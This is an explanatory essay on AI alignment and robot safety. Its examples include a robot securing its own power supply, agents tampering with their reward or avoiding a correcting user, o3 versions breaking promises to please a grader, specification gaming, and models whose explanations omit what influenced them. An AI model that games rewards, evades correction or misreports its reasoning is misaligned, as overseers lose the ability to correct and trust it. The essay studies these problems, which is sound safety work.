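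Readers debated this point in the comments on Byrnes's critique of the plan, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). One reader expected the actor and critic to develop world models of their own, and values to leak into the main world model. Byrnes answered that labeling the modules still helps because, even if the critic is a mass of uninterpretable numbers, engineers know where it is stored, what it does and what updates it. Both can be right, because knowing where the critic is makes it easier to study and retrain but does not keep values out of the other parts.

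### Writing down the right costs

Byrnes mainly objects to the second premise. LeCun gives examples of intrinsic costs but does not explain how to compute them, and Byrnes argues that three of the examples, hunger, pain and curiosity, would work against human control. If a low battery raises a robot's intrinsic cost and the robot predicts that its owner may not recharge it, the robot has a reason to secure its own access to power. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay running, gain resources and keep its goals from being changed.

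Byrnes thinks removing the three drives would not solve the problem. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a harmless goal, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentives. Treating the agent well would not be enough either, because people without social instincts do not become kind when others are kind to them.

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as discomfort at human pain. Byrnes had to guess how a designer would build them. He supposes that people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby humans feel joy and whether one is in pain. The designer trains a network to predict the scores, freezes it, and puts it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they praise it constantly. This scene could earn the best possible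 score on all five questions. He doesn't predict that an agent would do exactly this, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to avoid everything like it.

LeCun responds to safety worries by saying that designers can build guardrails into the cost function. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists both damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as intrinsic costs. LeCun sees this as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe, and argues that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, since a cost for a low battery is enough for it to apply.

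When a guardrail is one term in a sum, the other terms can also outweigh it. If the penalty for coming within a metre of a person is 2, the robot will still do it whenever that improves the rest of the sum by more than 2. Raising the penalty to 1,000 prevents this, but if the robot then estimates a 1 percent chance that someone is standing behind the coats, the expected penalty is 10, and it may never use the hallway again. Guardrails are most convincing for quantities that a sensor measures directly, such as speed and force.

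Byrnes objects that researchers could learn to build the capable parts of an agent long before anyone knows what to put in the cost module. He does not claim that the right costs are impossible to write. Human kindness suggests that a brain-like agent could be kind too, though he notes that a person might need to grow up with a human body in a human community to become kind.

### A fixed cost that reads a learned perception

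The intrinsic cost takes its input from perception and the world model, which both learn. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes what can go wrong. One version of a predictive model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose the first number is the home robot's confidence that someone is in the hallway, and its fixed cost is 10 times that number. Before retraining, 90 percent confidence gives a cost of 9. If retraining reverses the order of the numbers, the first number becomes 0.1 at the same confidence, so the cost falls to 1 and the robot drives on. The cost module hasn't changed, but its input now means something else. Byrnes raised the same difficulty in the discussion of his critique and could not see how LeCun's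 design would avoid it.

In Byrnes's model of the brain, the steering subsystem has its own senses. The visual cortex learns its categories, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a hawk, and cannot wire those neurons to an escape circuit. A separate innate detector solves this problem, so Byrnes would give an artificial agent two sensory systems as well.

The innate detectors are stable but crude, so the values that are easiest to fix in place are the simplest ones. The detectors can respond to heights, snakes and pain, but the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. A home robot could have fixed circuits for battery voltage and contact force, but penalizing it for entering a room when the owner would mind requires learned perception.

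One reader of Byrnes's critique suggested having the world model learn slowly enough that people could check each change and update the cost to match. The reader thought the model's most abstract levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. This would keep the cost meaningful but give up much of the benefit of an agent that learns.

### A planner that searches for the critic's mistakes

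Intrinsic costs beyond the planned actions have to come from the critic. LeCun suggests training it to reduce the squared error

‖IC(later state) − TC(earlier state)‖²

If the critic predicts a discomfort of 0.1 and the agent later experiences 0.7, the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36, and training raises the prediction. This corrects mistakes about situations the agent has experienced, but not about those it has only imagined.

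Planning makes such mistakes matter more. Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest estimated cost will be about 0.69 if the agent considers 10 plans and about 0.35 if it considers 1,000. The plans are all equally good, so the longer search has only found a larger error. Byrnes makes this argument about agents that can invent new technology, whose options include plans unlike anything in the critic's training.

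A designer could penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this might help, but expects the obvious versions to severely limit an agent's ability to learn and do research. He is more hopeful about tools that would let people read the trained critic directly. These could reveal a bad aim whether it came from the fixed cost or from the critic's errors.

Even without a planner, a trained agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In an experiment by Langosco and others, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

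### Reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can break the link between its reward and its task. It can change the program that computes the reward (the reward function) or corrupt the information the program receives.

They illustrate the first with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward is

R = a · (diamonds in the goal area) + b · (rocks in the goal area)

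The correct settings are a = 1 and b = −1, but the designer started the agent with them reversed. Visiting the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays optimally sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2, but under the correct settings it would receive 0.

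One remedy is for the agent to judge all imagined futures by its current reward function, so that changing the function brings no benefit by that measure. But if the agent also considers that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, it then avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function will always guide it, it neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that reward depends on the state of the world, not on the function's own settings.

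LeCun's Mode 2 seems to fit this safer pattern, since it scores imagined states with the current cost function and plans the whole series of actions itself. But the critic weakens this protection because it learns from recorded costs. If a fault once made the recorded discomfort drop to zero, the critic would learn to predict low discomfort from whatever caused the fault, and the planner would steer towards it.

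Immutability does not prevent the second kind of tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its view and collect reward for them. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. If the home robot's predicted state is "person ahead, camera covered", covering the camera does not help it, but if the state includes only what the camera would show, covering the lens is the easiest way to remove the person from that state. The remedy also needs a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs, so it has the same problem with learned perception.

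Protecting the module from tampering may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable. Brains are vulnerable too, since rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat. If nobody can modify the intrinsic cost, the owner also cannot correct a mistake in it. Even an agent with no incentive to tamper may have a badly chosen reward, a problem that Everitt and colleagues leave open.

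### Reward-seeking in language models

Language models have no cost module, but they provide the best recent evidence on how training a system to be more capable affects its priorities. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They examined how far each version followed its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, when the grader rewarded something other than what the developer wanted.

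They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

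| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The team also measured harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence increased during training, while the balance between users, developers and the law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

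To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the measurement identified that party. It did in most cases, but models trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected the effect of training that rewarded cheating on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

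An agent with a perfectly separate value module that contained only "please the grader" would also change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so the 78-point gap does not show that o3 mixes its values with its knowledge. The growth of the gap is more informative, because training meant to improve o3's abilities also unintentionally changed how much the grader's wishes counted. A fixed intrinsic cost is supposed to prevent this kind of drift.

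However, a language model's priorities are not completely hidden. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers used simple classifiers to read from the model's internal activity how easy a task would be to cheat on. Weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Researchers can therefore find and adjust some of what drives a model without a separate value module, though this is far from a full list of its values.

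The same paper reviews evidence on how well alignment training carries over to new situations. Schoen and others (2025) found that training against scheming carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Other studies found that rewarding a model for cheating led to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable reduces this effect but does not remove it. A model may have learned what its graders check instead of the value behind the check, and good scores don't show which it learned.

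### How far these results apply to a cost module

The o3 results are most relevant to the learned parts of LeCun's design. The critic and the Mode 1 policies are trained networks, and further training could change what they pursue, as it did in o3. The results provide little evidence about the fixed costs, which have no counterpart in a language model.

OpenAI would consider it a failure if o3 pursued its grader's approval, whereas LeCun's agent is meant to pursue a low cost. Because a kind of reward-seeking is part of LeCun's design, safety depends even more on specifying the cost well and preventing the agent from corrupting it.

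Both LeCun and Byrnes treat language models as a separate case. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) excludes them from its warning because they learn mainly by imitation rather than reinforcement. That exclusion becomes harder to justify as developers use more reinforcement learning, since the grader's influence on o3 grew during such training. But this evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming problems. LeCun said in a May 2025 interview, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. That claim is about ability and does not support his case for guardrails.

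### Swapping the value module

If an engineer replaced the home robot's intrinsic costs with a set that penalises every object that leaves the kitchen, and kept everything else, the robot in LeCun's design would not stop fetching cups at once, because its values are not all stored in one place.

| Part of the robot | Behaviour just after the swap |
|---|---|
| Perception, world model and motor skills | Still recognise cups, predict where people will walk and control the grip |
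| Mode 1 policies | Still fetch cups, because they do not use the cost |
| Critic | Still predicts low discomfort after a delivery |
| Mode 2 planning | Applies the new costs to the states it simulates, but adds the critic's old predictions |

The critic has to relearn from experience. Suppose it predicts a discomfort of 0.1 for a delivery, the new cost is 0.9, and each delivery closes a fifth of the remaining gap between them. After three deliveries the prediction is 0.49, and after ten it is 0.81. The Mode 1 policies may take longer, because they change only when the robot plans a trip in Mode 2 and trains them on the result. An engineer who corrects a dangerous cost would also need to switch off the old policies and retrain the critic before letting the robot move.

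In Byrnes's model of the brain, replacing a mouse's steering subsystem could immediately remove its innate escape from birds, because the replaced part contains that circuit. Its learned habits would fade only as the new rewards took effect. o3 has no separate steering subsystem to replace. Højmark and colleagues came closest to such a replacement by changing what the model believed about its grader, which altered its behaviour but not its regard for the grader.

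Replacing the robot's cost functions leaves its abilities intact, whatever the new functions are. This helps an owner who wants to correct the robot without teaching it to walk and grip again, but it equally helps an intruder, who could install harmful cost functions and keep the robot's map of the house and its knowledge of when people are home.

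## Safety where layers meet

A robot with well-chosen values and capable layers can still do harm, because orders and reports can go wrong between layers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of robot safety, *From bits to atoms*, that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. A wrong distance reading, for example, can lead to a wrong plan and then a collision. Attackers can also exploit the connections between layers, for instance with instructions that sound harmless but lead to a dangerous movement.

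### Subgoals that reward the wrong thing

In feudal learning, a worker earns its reward by reaching the subgoal, whether or not the larger task succeeds. Suppose the home robot's manager orders the worker to bring a cup of tea within 30 centimetres of the owner's hand. The worker earns 10 for doing so and loses 0.2 for each second it takes. The larger task carries a reward of 10 if the cup arrives full and −5 if the tea spills, but the worker never receives that reward.

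| How the worker carries the cup | Time | Worker's reward | Reward for the errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly and upright | 30 seconds | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 |
| Fast and tilted | 12 seconds | 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 | −5 |

The worker learns to carry the cup fast, which spills the tea. This is not reward tampering, because the worker changes neither the reward nor the information behind it. The designer could subtract 5 for tilting the cup more than 15 degrees, which would cut the reward for carrying it fast to 2.6, below the reward for carrying it slowly. But the designer has to anticipate the spilling, and the new reward still doesn't penalize knocking over a lamp.

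Rewards for intermediate steps have caused this kind of failure in real experiments. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, another agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

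Neither agent had a manager, but a subgoal reward can fail in the same way. If the home robot's worker earns 2 points for each grasp and 10 for a delivery, and a delivery takes 40 seconds, it earns 12 points for grasping the cup once and delivering it. It can earn 20 in the same time by picking the cup up and putting it down every 4 seconds. The worker gains nothing from this repetition if it loses the 2 points whenever the cup ends up anywhere but with the owner.

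A learner can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped being useful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. A feudal worker is designed to pursue its subgoals in this way, so safety depends on the manager no longer setting key collection as a subgoal when there are enough keys.

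Managers can learn to give unsafe orders. Suppose the manager receives a reward of 10 for each delivery, minus 0.1 for every second spent crossing the hallway. Its reward is then 9.2 if it orders an 8-second crossing and 8 if it orders a 20-second one. If the fast crossing hits someone once in 50 trips, but only the wheel controller has a bump sensor, the collisions don't lower the manager's reward, and it learns to choose the fast order. Subtracting 100 from the manager's reward for each collision would lower the average for the fast order to 9.2 − 100/50 = 7.2, and the manager would learn to choose the slow one.

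Information hiding makes feudal learning more efficient, but here it prevents the layer that causes the harm from detecting it. Reward hiding makes the problem worse, because a worker that slows down for a person misses its deadline and receives no reward.

### Every layer passes and the robot fails

Engineers can test each layer separately and still miss a failure of the whole system. Suppose they require every layer to respond within half a second. Perception takes 0.4 seconds to detect a person, the planner takes 0.4 seconds to order a stop, and the motor layer takes 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes. Each layer passes its test, but the delays add up to one second. A robot moving at one metre a second would therefore hit a person a metre away before it started to slow down.

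The same report can also mean different things in different layers. The worker might report "cup delivered" as soon as its gripper opens, while the planner treats that report as confirmation that the cup is standing on the table. Both layers could score perfectly on their own tests while cups fall on the floor. In Google DeepMind's simulated tabletop tasks, false reports of success did far more damage than missed successes.

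Feng and colleagues recommend testing the complete loop of sensing, deciding and moving. They also want robots to check each proposed action against physical limits, because a check on wording alone cannot detect that a movement is impossible or dangerous.

### Filters that can overrule any command

Alfred's collision rules ran no matter which behaviour the sequencer had chosen, and Hartley and Pipitone had argued that low levels sometimes need to override high ones. Modern safety filters also override higher levels, but with mathematical guarantees.

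*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two sets of states, and the guarantees depend on the difference between them. The allowable set contains every state that breaks no rule. The invariant set is the smaller part of it from which suitable commands can keep the robot allowable forever. A robot racing towards a person 10 centimetres away has not touched anyone yet, so its state is allowable, but it can no longer stop in time, so it is outside the invariant set. A filter has to act before the robot leaves the invariant set.

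The Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha described in 2001, switches between two controllers to combine the safety of a high-assurance one with the features of a high-performance one (Crenshaw, 2008). A sorting program can likewise run a fast, unverified routine, check the result, and, if the check fails, use a slow routine that has been proved correct. In the home robot, a learned controller could drive until the robot neared the edge of the invariant set, and then a simple braking controller would take over.

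A shield blocks individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens". An algorithm then uses the rules and a simplified model of the surroundings to compute which actions are safe in each state.

Suppose the home robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and each one-metre move uses 1 percent of the battery. When the robot is 6 metres from the charger with 8 percent left, the shield allows it to move another metre away, because it will then have 7 percent for a 7-metre return. The shield blocks the next metre, which would leave 6 percent for an 8-metre return. No errand could override this rule, whereas a motivational drive to recharge could be overridden by a stronger drive.

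*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all of its experiments, and often learned better. A shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works, but it needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when. If a worn battery loses 2 percent per metre and the model assumes a slower drain, the home robot will run out of charge on its way back.

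### Braking for a person in the hallway

A control barrier function, h, turns safety into a number that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. Suppose a machine's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x) · u, where u is the command. The command must satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes, with the first coming from the machine's existing motion and the second from the command. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with it, so h is allowed to fall quickly when the machine is far from danger but not at all at the boundary. As *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) explains, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's command.

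Suppose the home robot is moving at speed v towards someone standing a distance d away. It must stay at least 0.5 metres from the person, and it can brake at up to b = 2 metres per second squared. The command u is its acceleration. The obvious choice, h = d − 0.5, does not work, because this number changes at the rate −v, which does not include u. The filter would have nothing to adjust. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

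h = d − 0.5 − v² / (2b)

This h changes at the rate −v − v · u / b. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

u ≤ b · (2h / v − 1)

At one metre a second, the braking distance is 0.25 metres, and the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the person | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1.25 | 3 | Ordinary commands pass unchanged |
| 1 metre | 0.25 | −1 | The robot brakes at half strength |
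| 0.75 metres | 0 | −2 | The robot brakes fully |

If the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5, the robot speeds up at 2 metres from the person but brakes at 1 metre. It brakes even if the planner is still commanding acceleration or has stopped working.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the sensors are accurate, the model of its motion is correct, and the filter runs fast enough. Small errors can use up much of the half-metre margin:

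- If the sensor overestimates distances by 0.3 metres, the robot may stop 0.2 metres from the person.
- If a wet floor halves the braking force, a robot that starts braking at 0.75 metres stops at 0.25 metres.
- If the person walks towards the robot at one metre a second, the two touch just as the robot comes to rest.

A designer can allow for all three by making the robot brake earlier, but it will then move more slowly in crowded rooms. Even good mathematics can't protect a person the sensors miss altogether.

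*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers the use of barrier functions in robots that walk on stepping stones and in safety systems for cars. But keeping a machine safe can stop it from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which a filter stops a machine in the wrong place or makes it circle without reaching its target, even though the original controller would have reached it. Brooks's robot Allen had a similar problem when the pull of a goal and the push of a wall cancelled out.

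A filter also protects only against the dangers its designer specified. The braking filter would let the home robot carry hot coffee to a small child, as long as the robot stopped half a metre away.

### Training a robot model to avoid harm

Developers can instead train a vision-language-action model (VLA) to avoid harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a robot in simulated homes that contained hazards such as fragile objects packed together and knives near the edge of a table. Each violation adds 1 to a cost, and training seeks the highest task reward that keeps the average cost within a limit:

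average of Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ≤ limit

While the average cost is above the limit, the training algorithm increases the weight it gives to cost. The table compares the result with FLaRe, a method that trains mainly for success.

| Task | Violations per attempt, FLaRe | Violations per attempt, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
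| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find it and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

Across the three tasks, violations fell by 84 percent and success rose slightly. This is good evidence that safety training need not make a robot less useful, but eight violations per attempt would still be far too many in a real home. A limit on the average also allows rare disasters. For example, 99 attempts with no violations and one with 100 have the same average as 100 attempts with one violation each. Zhang and colleagues report that severe incidents also became much less severe, but the limit does not require this.

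*VLSA* (2025) similarly objects that such training usually treats safety as a soft goal, and proposes a layer that enforces hard constraints while the robot runs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, also contrasts safety built into training with filters added at deployment. The two approaches can be combined because a filter does not depend on how the model above it was trained.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) changes the training instead. It trains the robot to pursue the task reward only where a learned safety critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and to recover when it is near danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised success by 13 percentage points. Despite its name, the method does not compute a shield from formal rules. The critic learned from safety scores given by a vision-language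 model (VLM), so the VLM's mistakes can carry over to the robot.

Low cost can also be misleading. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an attempt may have few violations because it ended before the robot reached its goal. The paper therefore reports cost together with success and the length of each attempt.

### Robots that finish the task unsafely

Most robot benchmarks check only whether the robot completed the task, so they can have the same problem as a badly written subgoal. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. The checks limit contact force to 200 newtons, the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, and the movement of bystander objects to 5 millimetres. A limit does not apply if the task requires exceeding it, such as when a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

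Fifteen of the models completed more than 90 percent of the tabletop tasks, but they broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of attempts. In a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56 percent of successful attempts involved a rule violation. More capable models were not always safer. The humanoid model GR00T N1.7 succeeded 25 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA, but it followed the rules in 72 percent of attempts, compared with 77 percent for OpenVLA.

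These figures count small slips as well as serious ones, since nudging a salt shaker 6 millimetres is a violation. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure severity on a scale from 0 to 1. For contact force F above the limit, it is

severity = min(1, (F − 200) / 200)

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, and one of 500 newtons scores 1. The simulations contained no people, so they could not measure the risk of injury directly. Training π0.5 further with the benchmark's safety labels raised its share of safe attempts from 85 to 91 percent on one set of tasks. *SafeStage* (2026) looks for unsafe success over a longer period, including the moments before and after the robot handles an object.

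*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included simulated human hands and ended each attempt at the first safety violation. The best model, π0.5, succeeded without a violation in 35 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the task set. It beat GR00T N1.6, which has separate slow and fast systems, in all twelve sets. Splitting a controller by speed therefore does not guarantee safer movement, though the two models also differ in their training and in many other ways.

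In the hardest tests of moving around hands, π0.5 collided in 10 percent of attempts and succeeded in 51 percent. A conventional motion planner with exact information about the scene never collided and succeeded in 87 percent. The planner's results show what explicit rules can achieve with perfect perception, which a robot in a real house never has.

Many of the other failures were harmless. Robots hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object without hitting anything. But *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that weaker models tend to fail more dangerously, so a designer cannot count on an incompetent robot to stop. It also found that changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than changes in wording.

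### Dangers that a force sensor cannot detect

Only a layer that understands the situation can recognise that hot coffee is dangerous for a child. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test of such knowledge, and used AI models to write plain-language safety rules for robots.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of 319 written scenarios and a set of videos based on hospital injury reports. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92 percent of the written scenarios. On video, GPT-5 scored 40 points lower and Claude Opus 4.1 27 points lower.

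Another part of the test gave models a picture and one of the robot's physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle safely. They broke the limit in 39 to 75 percent of cases. Additional training on 200 examples gave one robotics model a lower violation rate than any of the major models. That training rewarded a fixed routine of listing every object and checking each one against the limit before answering.

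These scores are for models from September 2025. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, does better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind (2026) has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which directly tests the boundary between the planner and the VLA by checking whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

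A fast filter is still worth keeping beneath the planner because the planner's timing can be imprecise. When Gemini Robotics ER 2 locates an important moment in a video, such as when a cup becomes full, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot moving at one metre a second covers nearly a metre in that time. The planner is the right layer to refuse a task such as carrying coffee to a child, but the fast filter should decide when to brake.

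### Commands that a person can read

An owner or an automatic checker can stop a bad command only if its meaning is clear before the robot moves. In today's robots, the planning layer sends three main kinds of message to the motor layer.

| Message | Example | What a person can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Bring the medicine from the top drawer" | The object and the intended action | The route, speed and grip |
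| Skill call | Open drawer, target: top drawer | The exact skill and target, against a list of permitted ones | How the skill will move, and why the planner chose it |
| Learned vector | A list of numbers | Very little without special tools | Most of its meaning |

Skill calls are the easiest to check automatically, because a program can compare them with a fixed list, such as HomeBody's five skills. A sentence can express far more, but it can be vague. "Put it away", for example, could mean in the cupboard or in the bin. Learned vectors are the hardest to read. A classifier like the one Kobayashi and colleagues used might recover some of the vectors' meaning, but engineers would need to build and test one for each new model.

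Readable commands help only if the lower layer follows them, as Hi Robot's lower layer usually did. But Cui and colleagues found that robots in cluttered scenes sometimes made a stable, collision-free grasp of the wrong object, even though a person reading the command would have found nothing wrong with it.

### The argument for goals written in language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents are much less likely to escape human control. These programs store their beliefs, goals and plans as written sentences and repeatedly call a language model to act on them. One experiment they describe used such agents as the residents of a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes.

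Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect three benefits:

- A designer can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" instead of inventing a reward that an agent might satisfy by flipping a brick.
- The agent can work out that keys are useful only for opening chests, so it has no reason to collect extra ones.
- People, or another AI system, can read a dangerous plan and stop it.

They start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the risk that humanity permanently loses control to advanced AI, if such AI is built. It multiplies the probabilities of four steps:

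0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1, or 10 percent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make the first and third steps much less likely and the second somewhat less likely. If that means dividing the probabilities of the first and third by ten and the second by two, the risk falls to 0.05 percent. If the first and third are only halved and the second is cut by a quarter, the risk falls to about 1.9 percent. These reductions don't come from experiments, so the calculation shows only what the two philosophers' judgment would imply and doesn't measure how much safer such agents are.

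### Whether written plans show what drives behaviour

The main objection is that a language model might write one plan and act for other reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study by Turpin and others, in which a hint in the prompt influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the models' explanations did not mention it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make these mistakes when they tried it. However, they checked only one model, informally, and bias can come from training as well as from the prompt.

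The o3 experiments show how large such an influence can be. Copies of the model given the same written task behaved very differently because they had learned different things about their grader, and nobody could have predicted this from the task alone.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the language model inside an agent has little opportunity to pursue a hidden goal, because nobody tells it that its answers control anything. That premise no longer holds for the leading robots. Developers give Gemini Robotics ER 2 a list of the robot's controls as tools, so its input shows that its answers will move a machine.

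Sometimes the written reasoning does reveal the mistake. In an example from Jindal and colleagues, a model had to point to items a robot could touch without touching anything hot from friction. The model identified a smoking rope as something to avoid in its reasoning, but then pointed to the rope. Its reasoning had begun by misreading the request as one for the forbidden items. A person who read the text in time could have stopped the robot, but a checker that only checked whether the model had identified the danger would have approved the answer.

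A written subtask can also be partly redundant. π0.5 kept much of the benefit of its subtask training even when it skipped writing subtasks, so much of what guided its movements must have been in the network rather than in the text. A person can learn more from a written subtask when the lower layer is a separate model that receives only that text and the camera images, because an engineer can change the text and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

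Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a second, trusted model grade every plan for danger. If that model is smaller and faster than the planner, it may miss dangers the planner could have recognised. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models were generally worse at recognising physical risks. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 20 points below GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury.

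An agent that follows written goals more reliably is also more useful to someone with harmful goals. The philosopher Yum therefore objects that alignment work may increase the risk of misuse. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but replies that the original argument was only about humans losing control of AI.
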